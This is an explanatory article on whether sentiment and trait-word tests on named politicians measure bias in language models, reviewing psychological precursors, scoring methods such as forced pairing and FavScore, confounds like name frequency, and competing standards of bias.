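# Do sentiment and trait tests on named public figures measure bias in language models?

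## What an association probe is and where it comes from

An association probe is a test that infers how a language model regards a person from the words, ratings or labels the model attaches to that person's name. A researcher might ask a model to describe a senator in five adjectives, rate a chief executive's honesty from 1 to 7, or divide a list of adjectives between two presidential candidates. The adjectives are trait words, meaning words with a good or bad sense, such as "honest" or "corrupt", that serve as answer options or rating items. The test produces a number called an association score. If one candidate is assigned "honest" and "capable" and the other "corrupt" and "weak", their scores differ, and the researcher usually wants to know whether the difference counts as bias.

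Psychologists developed the predecessors of these tests for human subjects, mostly to study attitudes towards social groups. Many of the problems with using probes on named people come from these origins.

### Language models and measurement

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common surname may be a single token, while a rare one may be split into three or four. Given "Senator Adams is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including "honest" and "corrupt". To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

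Those probabilities come first from pretraining. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The model then tends to put "honest" after a name if such sentences were common in the text, regardless of who wrote them or why. Next, developers train the model on human feedback. People compare or grade its answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred answers more probable. This stage can teach a chat model to decline when a user asks for a politician's worst qualities. A company that builds a product on the model usually adds a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's text that may, for example, require neutrality on party politics. An association score therefore describes a model with particular training and instructions, and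 two products that run on the same model can yield different scores.

Suppose a school prints a spelling test in very small type. Pupils with poor eyesight will do badly even if they spell well. Eyesight is a confound, something other than the quality being tested that can produce the same score. Reprinting the test in large type is a control, a change to the design that removes a confound or shows how much of the score it accounts for. The test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures spelling rather than eyesight or patience. Most of the argument about association probes concerns their construct validity.

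### Adjectives, scales and reaction times

The earliest precursor of the probes is the adjective checklist. In 1933 the psychologists Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly gave Princeton students a list of adjectives and asked which ones fitted various ethnic and national groups. Later researchers repeated the exercise, and *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compares the results. The top five adjectives for African Americans were lazy, ignorant, musical, religious and stupid in 1933, and loud, loyal, musical, religious and aggressive in 2012.

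In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Asch (1946) used a checklist to measure impressions of a single imaginary person. He read students a list of seven traits, then had them choose the word that suited the person better from pairs of opposites such as generous and ungenerous. Ninety students heard a list that included "warm"; 76 heard the same list with "cold" in its place. The change shifted the choices on generosity, happiness, humour and seven other qualities, but barely affected honesty, reliability or strength. When Asch left the word out and added warm–cold to the pairs, 23 of 56 students judged the person warm, and those students' other choices shifted towards those of the original "warm" group. Because one trait word can shift judgments on ten others, a probe with twenty adjectives may provide far fewer than twenty independent pieces of information.

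Asch acknowledged that forced choice makes an impression look more fragmented than it is and pushes people to pick between extremes they might prefer to avoid. He thought it quite adequate for comparing groups under different conditions, but relied on written sketches to learn what the impressions were like.

*The Measurement of Meaning* (Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum, 1967; first published in 1957) presented the semantic differential, which lets a respondent mark a point (typically one of seven) between two opposites, such as fair and unfair, instead of choosing one. Osgood's group found that, across large collections of such scales, a general good–bad dimension accounted for most of the variation, which fits Asch's findings. They proposed the method for general use, including in political science, and campaign researchers used such scales during the 1972 presidential race to measure how American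 voters saw the candidates. A low mark for honesty meant that voters thought a candidate dishonest, whether or not he was.

Checklists and scales use direct questions, and people can shade their answers. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, tried to avoid this by timing people instead. In their Implicit Association Test, a person sorts words with two keys. In the version on race, the person sorts first names as Black or White, then other words as pleasant or unpleasant. A combined task follows, in which White names and pleasant words might share the left key while Black names and unpleasant words share the right. The person then repeats the task with the names switched to the opposite keys. If the person sorts faster in one arrangement, the researchers infer that the categories that share a key in that arrangement are more strongly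 associated.

On a timed test, 26 White students responded on average 179 milliseconds faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words than when Black names did. On paired-adjective scales such as honest–dishonest, 19 of the 26 had expressed either no preference or a preference for Black people, but all but one of those 19 showed a preference for White names on the timed test.

Greenwald and colleagues acknowledged that familiarity alone, rather than prejudice, might have produced the delay, because the students knew the White names better and people tend to like what is familiar. Part of their reply came from an earlier experiment, in which 32 students sorted flowers against insects and musical instruments against weapons. The insect and weapon words were substantially more common, yet the students were faster when flowers and instruments were paired with pleasant words, which familiarity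 cannot explain. Familiarity could still have contributed to the result on race, and the researchers said the question needed more work. The same concern, with word counts in place of human familiarity, is now one of the main objections to association probes on language models.

Later critics also suggested that a person may be quick at a pairing because they know what their culture thinks, whether or not they agree. Knowing a view is even harder to distinguish from agreeing with it in a language model, because pretraining fits the model to what people have written.

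### From word vectors to prompts

To adapt the test for machines, researchers needed a substitute for reaction time. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) used the closeness of word vectors in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which *Science* published the following year. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word by the words that appear around it, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Using vectors computed from web text and a measure of the angle between them, they found that flower names lay nearer to pleasant words than insect names did. They also found a range of other known human biases. They distinguished morally neutral associations, as with flowers and insects, from problematic ones, as with race and gender, and from others that are "simply veridical", such as those that mirror how many men and women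 actually work in an occupation. The veridical kind matters a great deal for named people, because an association can be strong and one-sided and still be true.

These early vectors were fixed, so "bank" had the same numbers whether it meant a riverbank or a place to keep money. Newer models compute a new vector for each context, and researchers adapted the test by placing the names in near-empty sentences such as "This is Kate". Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, reran several of these adaptations and found the scores highly sensitive to small decisions. For ELMo, an early contextual model, the published score for linking men with career and women with family was −0.38, which runs against the stereotype, but Husse and Spitz got 1.38. They traced the discrepancies on ELMo to a coding error that had fetched the wrong vectors. Under the same sentence-based method, only one of their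 eight tests, the one about flowers and insects, gave a significant score in all five models.

*Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, links the shift from vectors to prompts with the difficulty of interpreting what goes on inside large models. A more practical obstacle was that companies often give outsiders no access to the vectors. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) rewrote the test as an ordinary request, in the form of a forced pairing task. The prompt gives the model a shuffled list of words and two names, such as Julia and Ben, and tells it to write one of the names after each word.

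Bai and colleagues ran a word association test on eight models trained with human feedback and found stereotyped answers for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tried. In one run, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". On a standard bias benchmark, the same model correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of the questions that didn't give enough information for an answer. That gap is the main argument for indirect tests, because human feedback seems to have trained the model to handle recognisable questions about prejudice without changing which words it pairs with which group. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) adds a more general argument for using prompts, that a model's written answers are closer than its vectors to the behaviour psychologists observe in people. The parallel has limits,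 and Bai and colleagues say they don't intend to anthropomorphise the models or draw conclusions about the mechanism behind the answers.

Researchers still use the task. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to models that can write out their reasoning before they answer, and reported that reasoning reduced bias in some cases but not all.

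Hofmann and colleagues reused the checklist and found a similar gap. When they asked GPT-4 openly about African Americans, its top adjectives were passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant. When they showed it texts in African American English and asked about the writer, without mentioning race, the top five were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. Training with human feedback appeared to widen the gap. This design would be hard to copy for a particular senator, because the prompt more or less has to include the senator's name, which brings in any caution the model has learned about naming politicians.

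### From groups to named people

In nearly all of this work, the names stood for groups. The 1998 test used names such as Latonya and Heather, drawn from lists of 25 for each group. Because these names refer to no one in particular, no fact about Heather can justify linking her with "lucky", and none about Julia can make "wedding" fit her better than "office". If a model consistently leans one way, the cause must be the group the name suggests or some accidental feature of the name itself. Bai and colleagues could therefore define bias as stereotypical association and treat zero as the unbiased score. Names represent groups imperfectly, however. Husse and Spitz point out that first names indicate age and religion as well as race, and identify some groups poorly.

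Putting a real politician in the slot has the advantage that an unambiguous full name identifies exactly the person in question. But that person has a record, so zero is no longer obviously the right answer. A finance minister convicted of taking bribes should score closer to "corrupt" than a colleague with a clean history, and a model that scored the two alike would be inaccurate rather than fair. The person also has a reputation, meaning the evaluation of them in public sources, which may be kinder or harsher than the record warrants. Press coverage varies too, so some politicians appear often in the training text and others hardly at all.

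Averaging also helps less when the test is about one politician. With 25 names per group, the oddities of any one name partly average out. A politician has one name and perhaps a few variants, so the name's length in tokens, its rarity and the other people who share it all directly affect the score. Greenwald and colleagues could have looked for Black and White names that their students knew equally well, but someone studying a particular prime minister can't choose the name.

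### Adams and Brook

Suppose Adams and Brook are two invented politicians of similar rank. Adams's name appears a million times in a model's training text, and Brook's appears ten thousand times. A researcher gives the model ten good trait words and ten bad ones and tells it to write one of the two names after each. The model assigns Adams seven of the good words and three of the bad, and Brook the rest. The split is much the same when the researcher repeats the test. It could have several causes.

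- The model may be biased, favouring Adams without good reason, perhaps because the training text or the people who graded its answers leaned towards Adams's party.
- Adams may have a deserved reputation. On the public record Adams is the more honest and capable of the two, and the model reproduces what is there.
- Name frequency, which is how often the written name occurs in a body of text, may raise the score by itself, if common names attract pleasant words for statistical reasons that have nothing to do with the politician. This count differs from the figure of a million, which is Adams's training exposure: how often the person occurs under any unambiguous name or alias. The bare word "Adams" also belongs to two American presidents and a great many other people.
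- Prominence, or how well known a person is in the world, may matter. The model has plenty of material on Adams, good and bad. It may have so little on Brook that Brook ends up with whatever words are left over.
- The wording may have done it. Perhaps Adams's name always came first in the prompt, or the good words included "experienced" and "influential", which suit a famous politician whatever their character.

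More than one of these can be true at once, and some contribute to others. A politician who governs well may win re-election and so get more coverage, which increases both how often the name appears and how familiar the public is with the politician. A seven-to-three split is compatible with any of these.

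## How the main tests turn answers into scores

The seven-to-three split between Adams and Brook is a count of words. A researcher has to convert it into a score to compare it with other results, and the conversion affects what the score can mean. Some tests make the model choose between two people. Others have it rate one person at a time, name the politician who best fits an adjective, or write a description that a second prompt then scores. The results below are for older models, released by spring 2025, but the scoring methods work on any model that writes text.

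### Choosing between two names

For the forced pairing task, Bai and colleagues draw equal numbers of words from two lists, then shuffle the words and the order of the names. In a test on Adams and Brook, one list would hold good trait words and the other bad ones. The score is then:

score = (Adams's share of the good words) + (Brook's share of the bad words) − 1

Suppose each list has eight words. If Adams gets seven of the good words and Brook gets six of the bad ones, the score is 7/8 + 6/8 − 1 = 0.625. A model that flipped a coin for every word would on average give each person half of each list, so subtracting 1 makes its average score zero. A score of 1 means Adams got all the good words and Brook all the bad ones, and −1 means the reverse. GPT-4's answer about "white" and "black", described earlier, scores 1. In a typical answer on school subjects, GPT-4 gave "girl" five of the seven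 humanities and "boy" five of the seven sciences, for a score of 0.43.

Bai and colleagues' printed formula doesn't match their worked examples. The examples divide by the number of words in each list, as above, but the formula divides by the number of words each name received. This barely changes the score for Adams and Brook. Adams received nine words, seven of them good, and Brook received seven, six of them bad, so the printed formula gives 7/9 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.63. The difference is larger if the model gives Adams every word except one bad one. Dividing by list then gives 8/8 + 1/8 − 1 = 0.125, which is close to no preference, while the printed formula gives 8/15 + 1/1 − 1 = 0.53. If Adams gets all sixteen words, the printed formula divides by zero. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* defines the score by list. That version is safer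 for named people, because one may be so much better known that the model writes that name after almost every word.

The list version's score also has a simpler formula. Every bad word goes to either Adams or Brook, so the score equals Adams's share of the good words minus Adams's share of the bad ones, or 7/8 − 2/8 = 0.625. The same calculation for Brook gives 1/8 − 6/8 = −0.625. Brook's figure is always the negative of Adams's, so the test produces one number for the pair, and a separate score for each person can't be calculated from it.

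It follows that nobody can tell from the 0.625 whether the model favours Adams or disfavours Brook. Imagine a way to read off a model's attitude to each politician on a scale from 0 to 10, with 5 as neutral, and three models with these attitudes:

| | Adams | Brook | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 5 | Likes Adams, neutral on Brook |
| Model B | 5 | 1 | Neutral on Adams, dislikes Brook |
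| Model C | 9 | 8 | Likes both |

If each model gives the good words to the politician it places higher and the bad words to the other, all three models score 1. Model C scores 1 despite a one-point gap because a forced choice measures the direction and consistency of a preference but gives little information about its size.

A score of zero is also ambiguous. The model may have split both lists evenly, or it may have written "Adams" after all sixteen words, good and bad. Reporting the two shares separately would distinguish these cases.

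A single run is also noisy. If a model chose at random, its score on two lists of eight words would have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.25, so a score of 0.25 in either direction would not be unusual. Bai and colleagues therefore average the scores from many runs, varying the order and phrasing. Between March and May 2024 they tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and four open models from the Llama family, using more than 33,000 prompts. Larger models tended to give more stereotyped answers, and the two smallest, Alpaca-7B and LLaMA2Chat-7B, scored significantly lower than the rest.

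*Could you be wrong* (2025) examines whether a follow-up question can make a model identify its own biases. It notes that researchers call these associations implicit partly because the prompt asks only for the pairing. The output is a list of words with a name after each, so a researcher has no stated reasons to check. If the list includes "corrupt – Brook", the model could have made that pairing because of a conviction in the public record, because of a rumour, or because the word was left over.

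### Rating one person at a time

Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, asked models about the leaders of 197 states one at a time, so that each leader gets a separate score. Their FavScore uses 39 questions adapted from opinion polls, including those of the US-based Pew Research Center. Four questions cover general approval, ten cover policy areas such as the economy and healthcare, and 17 cover traits, such as whether the leader is honest and trustworthy, likeable, or able to get things done. Another four ask about feelings such as hope and fear, and the last four ask about the country's prospects.

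The researchers chose these from more than 300 poll items. They excluded questions that clearly reflected democratic values, such as those on civil rights, and reworded questions of fact as questions of opinion. For instance, the prompt asks whether the model approves of a leader's handling of the economy, not whether the leader is boosting it. This makes the items easier to compare across very different governments, but it also removes answers that researchers could have checked against economic data.

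The prompt gives the leader's name, one question and four options from "strongly disapprove" to "strongly approve", and tells the model to write out its reasoning before it picks one. The researchers number the options from 1 to 4 and rescale each answer x:

s = (x − 2.5) / 1.5

A leader's FavScore is the average of the model's answers to 39 questions, with the four answer options scored as −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1. If the model refuses some questions, the average covers only the ones it answered. There is no neutral option, so a model with no basis for an answer has to lean one way or refuse.

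The scores are easy to misread as small, because a leader who got a plain "approve" on every question would score only 0.33. If Adams got 27 answers of "approve" and 12 of "disapprove", the score would be 0.128. If Brook got 18 and 21, the score would be −0.026. That gap of about 0.15 comes from nine different answers out of 39. Two of the questions ask whether the leader's actions would typically evoke anger or fear, so those answers must be reversed before averaging if a high score is to mean approval. The published formula doesn't include this step, so it is unclear whether they were reversed.

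In May 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked eight models each question about each leader, once in English and once in Mandarin. They then used a standard political science dataset to sort the leaders into democratic and authoritarian groups. The dataset has no category for about twenty of the leaders, mostly those of very small states. The table gives the average FavScore for each group and the percentage of questions that produced no valid answer.

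| Model | English: democratic | English: authoritarian | Mandarin: democratic | Mandarin: authoritarian | No valid answer (English / Mandarin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.7% / 8.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 33.0% / 33.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.01 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 15.9% / 24.5% |
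| Grok 3 Beta | 0.19 | −0.05 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.3% / 68.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.5% / 12.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.11 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 3.4% / 1.6% |
| Ministral-8B | −0.02 | −0.21 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 3.6% / 0.0% |

All eight models rated democratic leaders higher on average in both languages. The gap ranged from 0.14 to 0.24 in English, and in Mandarin it was narrower for six models and slightly wider for Gemini and Grok. The researchers suggest that English training text may stress democratic ideas, and that state-aligned text or translation effects may have influenced the Mandarin answers.

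The levels are harder to interpret than the gaps. Ministral-8B gave authoritarian leaders 0.28 in Mandarin, which is more than any model gave democratic leaders in English. But its ratings of both groups rose steeply from English to Mandarin, and a general tendency towards positive ratings in Mandarin would produce that pattern without any specific bias towards autocrats. So although a FavScore describes one person, it has no fixed neutral point. A score of 0.28 for Brook would be high from GPT-4o in English but ordinary from Ministral in Mandarin, so a researcher needs a model's scores for many other people before calling any one score favourable.

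Group averages also hide how individual leaders score. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was among the five highest-rated leaders for seven of the eight models in English. Xi Jinping was in the top five for both Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, in both languages. Paul Kagame of Rwanda, whom the dataset classes as authoritarian, was in the top five for several models. A single politician's score lacks the benefit of averaging over many names and rests on one run of 39 questions.

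The researchers advise caution with the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and for Grok 3 Beta in Mandarin, because of the models' refusals. Claude gave no valid answer to about a third of the questions in each language. Grok gave none to more than two thirds of the questions in Mandarin, but gave valid answers to almost all of them in English. Valid answers could also be evasive. In a sample of written reasons classified by Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 33% of Claude's Mandarin answers took a clear position.

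In the models that refused often, refusals were about equally common for democratic and authoritarian leaders, so the researchers conclude that excluding refusals is unlikely to bias the comparison between the two groups. But refusals can still distort comparisons between individual leaders. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was one of Claude's five highest-rated leaders in English, but his score came from only 16 of the 39 questions. Min Aung Hlaing of Myanmar, who was rated near the bottom, had answers to all 39. If a model mostly answers the flattering questions about one politician and every question about another, part of the difference between their scores comes from which questions it answered.

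### Asking which candidate fits an adjective

For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models "Which 2024 US presidential candidate is" followed by one of 27 phrases, such as "most likeable". They repeated the questions almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024 and asked each one in 22 versions, some of which began with a statement like "I am a Democrat" or ended with an instruction like "Explain your reasoning".

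The 12 systems tested were four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, three Claude models from the 3 and 3.5 generations, Gemini 1.0 Pro, the search service Perplexity, and versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro that could search the web. The adjective results list 11 of them.

The models answered in free text, so Cen and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o mini, to score each answer between 0 and 1 on how well it matched each of five labels: "Trump", "Harris", "Biden", "Other" and "Unsure". For the main results, they dropped "Other" and "Unsure" and rescaled the remaining three scores to add up to 100.

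In an invented race between Adams, Brook and a third candidate, Clark, suppose the numbers for "most honest" are 0.10 for Adams, 0.05 each for Brook and Clark, 0 for "Other" and 0.80 for "Unsure". After rescaling, Adams has 50 and the other two have 25 each. Adams has a large lead even though the model mostly declined to answer. Cen and colleagues therefore also report a refusal rate, the share of the total that went to "Other" and "Unsure", which is 80% here.

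Trump scored high on "divisive", "charismatic", "temperamental" and "corrupt", and low on "collaborative", "compassionate" and "diplomatic". Harris scored high on "compassionate" and "honorable" and low on "corrupt" and "divisive". Biden scored higher than both on "collaborative", "diplomatic", "pragmatic" and "principled". Harris and Trump scored about the same on several of the words that matter most in judging a politician, including "competent", "ethical", "qualified" and "trustworthy".

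Refusal rates were above 40% for every adjective. Models refused more often on "weak", "incompetent" and "ethical" than on "tenacious", "popular" and "divisive". In the detailed results, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus refused most and Perplexity by far the least. The paper's introduction gives a different ranking, with the GPT models highest and Gemini lowest. The refusal rate is only a rough measure. To save money, the researchers cut answers off after 128 tokens, and some models with web search reached that limit while still restating the question. Those answers would presumably also count as "Unsure".

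Biden scored well even though he had left the race on 21 July, two days before these queries began. The researchers added Harris and kept Biden in the scoring to follow changes over time. But the prompt doesn't list the candidates, so each model has to get them from its training text or a web search. All the models came out before July 2024, and eight of the 12 had no access to the web. Those eight were trained on text in which Biden was the expected Democratic candidate, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still wrote in one of its later answers that Harris wasn't the confirmed nominee. Biden's lead on "diplomatic" may therefore come partly from answers that treated the contest as one between him and Trump.

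The scores also changed during the study. Cen and colleagues compared the averages up to 5 August, the date they give for Harris's nomination, with those afterwards. Biden's share fell for every adjective except "incompetent". Because the three shares have to add up to 100, the combined share of the other two rose by the same amount each time his fell.

- On "charismatic", "compassionate", "diplomatic", "likable", "popular" and "weak", among others, they went almost entirely to Harris.
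- On "competent", "decisive", "qualified", "tenacious" and "trustworthy", they went mostly to Trump.
- On "fragile" and "effective", the two split them evenly.

The researchers raise the possibility that the models came to associate Trump more closely with traits such as trustworthiness once Biden was no longer a candidate, but they don't treat the comparison as a causal analysis because too much else changed over the autumn. The way the score is calculated can also produce a rise on its own.

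If Adams and Brook each have 0.2 for "most competent" in the invented race and Clark has 0.4, rescaling gives them shares of 25, 25 and 50. If Clark then withdraws and the models mention Clark less, so that Clark's number drops to 0.1, the shares become 40, 40 and 20. Adams gains 15 points even though the models' answers match Adams exactly as well as before.

A person's score depends on the comparison set, meaning the other people in the test. This affects every design in which people compete for the same words. In a forced pairing task, the same model would probably assign "honest" to Adams every time he was paired with a convicted fraudster, but to the other person if that were a widely admired judge. A result such as "the model links Adams with honesty" is therefore incomplete without stating who Adams was compared with. Researchers can reduce the problem by testing a person against many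 others and reporting how much the score varies, but the choice of those others still affects the average. FavScore avoids direct competition because each prompt names a single leader, so comparison matters only when a researcher asks whether a score is high or low.

### Describing first, rating afterwards

All of these prompts openly ask the model to evaluate someone. Chatbot users seldom ask for a choice between "approve" and "strongly approve", and are more likely to ask who somebody is. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) built their test around that more natural question in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. They argue that models answer direct questions about values inconsistently and react strongly to small changes in wording, so such answers may be a poor guide to ordinary use.

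The test has two stages. In the first, the researchers prompt a model with "Tell me about" followed by the person's name. In the second, they open a new conversation, present the description as something that "someone" wrote, and ask the same model what the writer likely thinks of the person. The model must choose one of five labels from "very negative" to "very positive", which the researchers convert to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The 2024 preprint of the study, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, gives an example about Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked secret US National Security Agency files. Claude wrote that his revelations had sparked a global debate about privacy, then labelled its description "neutral", for a score of 0.5.

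Buyl and colleagues chose this wording by testing alternatives in prompts about 200 people and keeping the template with the fewest invalid responses. Asking for a description first was very important for getting a label at all. An extra question about the person's morality often led to refusals, so they dropped it. Models also judged a description more readily when a new conversation attributed it to an unnamed "someone" than they stated a view after writing it themselves. This process selected the prompt that models answer most reliably, which doesn't guarantee that it measures their attitudes best.

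In November and December 2024, the researchers ran the test on 19 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini, Grok 1.5, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek V2.5 and several from Russia and Arab countries. They asked each model about 3,991 politically relevant people in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages it supported. This produced 307,307 responses across 77 model-language combinations.

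GPT-4o compared each description with the person's Wikipedia summary to filter out mistaken identities and inventions. About 14% of the responses failed this check because the description didn't match or the model being tested had refused to answer. After two further filters, 257,417 responses about 3,978 people remained. Everyone on the list had a Wikipedia summary in all six languages, so the study provides little evidence about politicians as obscure as Brook.

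The weak point is that each model grades its own text. If two models write the same paragraph about Adams, but one labels it "positive" and the other labels it "neutral", their scores differ by 0.25. A model may also write warmly about Adams and then label the text neutral, which hides the warmth. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that each score combines how a model writes about a person with how it rates that writing.

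They considered two alternatives. Using a single model to grade all the texts would have brought that model's ideology into every score. Having every model grade every text could have helped separate writing from judging, but it would have cost far more and made the statistics much more complicated.

Self-grading is less of a problem when comparing Adams and Brook within one model, because a generally strict or lenient grader treats both descriptions alike. But the second prompt includes the person's name, so a model that had learned negative associations with Brook might give a harsher label to a description of Brook than to the same words about Adams. A name swap, which changes only the name in a text, could test for this.

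Use of the rating scale also differs between models and languages. Most labels were "positive" or "very positive", but the German model Teuken tended to answer "very negative". Responses were more positive on average in Arabic and Chinese than in other languages, and least positive in Russian. Subtracting each language's average to correct for this can create disagreements that don't exist. For example, every model gave Nicholas Winton, who helped to rescue Jewish children from Czechoslovakia before the Second World War, the highest label, "very positive". Lowering all the Chinese scores to match the English average would have made him appear less admired in Chinese, even though the labels were identical. The researchers left the scores as they were and concentrated on the largest differences between groups of models, or on averages over people with similar politics.

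The clearest of those differences was between American models prompted in English and Chinese models prompted in Chinese. The people the American models rated much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models rated more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison can't show how much the prompt language and the model's country of origin each contributed, because both change together.

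Models from the same country also differed. Among American models tested in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than the rest to people associated with progressive causes, and xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Buyl and colleagues decline to call any of these differences bias because, they argue, there is no neutral position from which to measure it.

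Their conclusions rest on averages over many models or many people, and the evidence about any single politician is much weaker. Each model wrote one description of each person in each language, so its score for Adams in English comes from a single label on a five-point scale. One admiring phrase might change that label from "positive" to "very positive", which would raise the score by 0.25. To find out whether a model consistently describes Adams more warmly than Brook, a researcher would need many descriptions of both.

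## When a difference in scores counts as bias

Suppose a researcher collects several hundred descriptions of Adams and Brook, and the model's labels for Adams come out higher on average. It is tempting to conclude that the model is biased towards Adams. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The model scores Adams above Brook.
2. The difference comes from how the model represents the two people, not from an artefact of the test.
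3. Nothing about the two people justifies the difference.
4. The difference affects uses of the model where it should not.

An association score bears directly only on the first of these.

### What each premise needs

Premise 1 requires a difference that persists when someone repeats the test. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) takes three checks from human testing. A researcher can run the same prompt again, reword it without changing its meaning, and see whether related items agree, so that a model that rates Adams as more honest also rates him as more trustworthy. Lin describes an experiment in which renaming two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had shown. If a change that small puts Brook ahead of Adams, premise 1 is true for only one wording of the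 test.

For premise 2, Lin uses a causal definition of validity, under which a test measures an attribute only if the test-taker has that attribute and changes in it cause changes in the score. The model would therefore need something like an evaluation of Adams among its internal numbers, and changes in that evaluation would have to change the score. Name frequency, prominence and question wording could each produce a gap in scores without any such evaluation. Repeating the test may not reveal the problem. Lin compares this to putting a clinical thermometer in boiling water, where it gives the same maximum reading every time and you learn little about the water.

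Premise 4 requires a link between the score and something people use the model for. Researchers can't assume this link, because models' answers to personality questionnaires often don't match their behaviour. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found a similar gap. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harms, in which a system distributes jobs, credit or other goods unfairly, as a reason for the research, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them.

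Blodgett and colleagues also argue that representational harms, such as portraying a group less favourably, matter in their own right. On that view, an unfair description of Brook arguably satisfies premise 4 as soon as somebody reads it, even if it changes no votes. But people don't normally read lists of adjectives split between two politicians, so a researcher still has to show that the same slant appears in ordinary answers. Their argument is also about social groups and the hierarchies between them, and a head of government is in a very different position. A slanted answer about Brook may mainly harm voters who wanted an accurate one.

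Measuring the model alone cannot establish premise 3. Lin's checks help show what a score measures, but not whether the difference is fair. Blodgett and colleagues call the analysis of bias "inherently normative" because it depends on a view of how systems ought to behave. They found no apparent ethical concern behind 32% of the papers they surveyed, and only vague motivations or none in 16%. They recommend stating which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. In the case of Adams and Brook, that includes stating what would count as a good reason for a difference.

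### Deserved and undeserved reputations

The most obvious good reason for a difference in scores is a reputation that evidence about the person's conduct supports. A court might have convicted Brook of taking bribes, and newspapers might have reported the trial. Or a rival's newspapers might have repeated a bribery story about Brook for years, although two inquiries found nothing to support it. The word "corrupt" could follow Brook's name equally often in both cases. A model that had learned only which words go together would then give Brook the same score in both, though only the first reputation is deserved. To tell the cases apart, the researcher has to read the court records and the inquiry reports.

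A reputation can also be better than the person deserves. If Adams took bribes and nobody found out, a high score for honesty is wrong, but no model could have learned about the bribes from its training text. The researcher has to decide whether to compare scores with the truth or with the evidence available when the developer trained the model. Using the available evidence seems fairer for judging the model, but the truth matters more to someone relying on its answers.

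### Five standards of bias

There are at least five standards for deciding when a difference counts as bias, and they can conflict. Suppose a model rates Adams's honesty at 70 out of 100 and Brook's at 50, a gap of 20 points. The comparison figures below are all invented.

| Standard | The model is biased if | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment | it scores the two people differently | A gap of zero | 20 points towards Adams |
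| Departure from the evidence | its gap differs from the one the evidence supports | Experts who studied both records give 65 and 55 | 10 points towards Adams |
| Departure from public opinion | its gap differs from the one in polls | Voters give 60 and 62 | 22 points towards Adams |
| Reliance on a name | changing the name changes its answer about a text that already settles the question | It gives the same answer with either name | No bias |
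| Difference between models | no model is the neutral reference, so only relative differences count | A second model gives 75 and 45 | 10 points towards Brook, relative to the second model |

Apart from reliance on a name, all of these standards use the same calculation:

departure = (model's score for Adams − model's score for Brook) − (reference score for Adams − reference score for Brook)

Definitions of bias differ in where the reference scores come from. If bias means unequal treatment, the reference gap is zero. Subtracting the reference gap from the model's gap makes sense only if both sets of scores use the same scale. This is a serious obstacle for trait words, because there is no agreed way to convert a court record into a share of positive adjectives.

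### Equal treatment and the evidence

Equal treatment is an attractive standard because the researcher doesn't have to decide which politician is better, which leaves less room for the researcher's own politics. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, add that neutrality respects people's freedom to make up their own minds, and that people can reasonably disagree about which political view is best. The standard also catches some suspicious differences. Peterson (2024), in *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, gives an example from GPT-4o. When a user was thinking of campaigning for Joe Biden, the reply began with "That's great!", but when the candidate was Donald Trump, it called campaigning "a significant decision". Two replies are weak evidence, but a consistent pattern of this kind would need explaining.

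The main objection is that people's conduct differs, as with the finance minister convicted of taking bribes. A researcher could restrict the standard to politicians who are alike in relevant ways, but would need evidence about their records to tell who is alike, and so would mostly be using the second standard.

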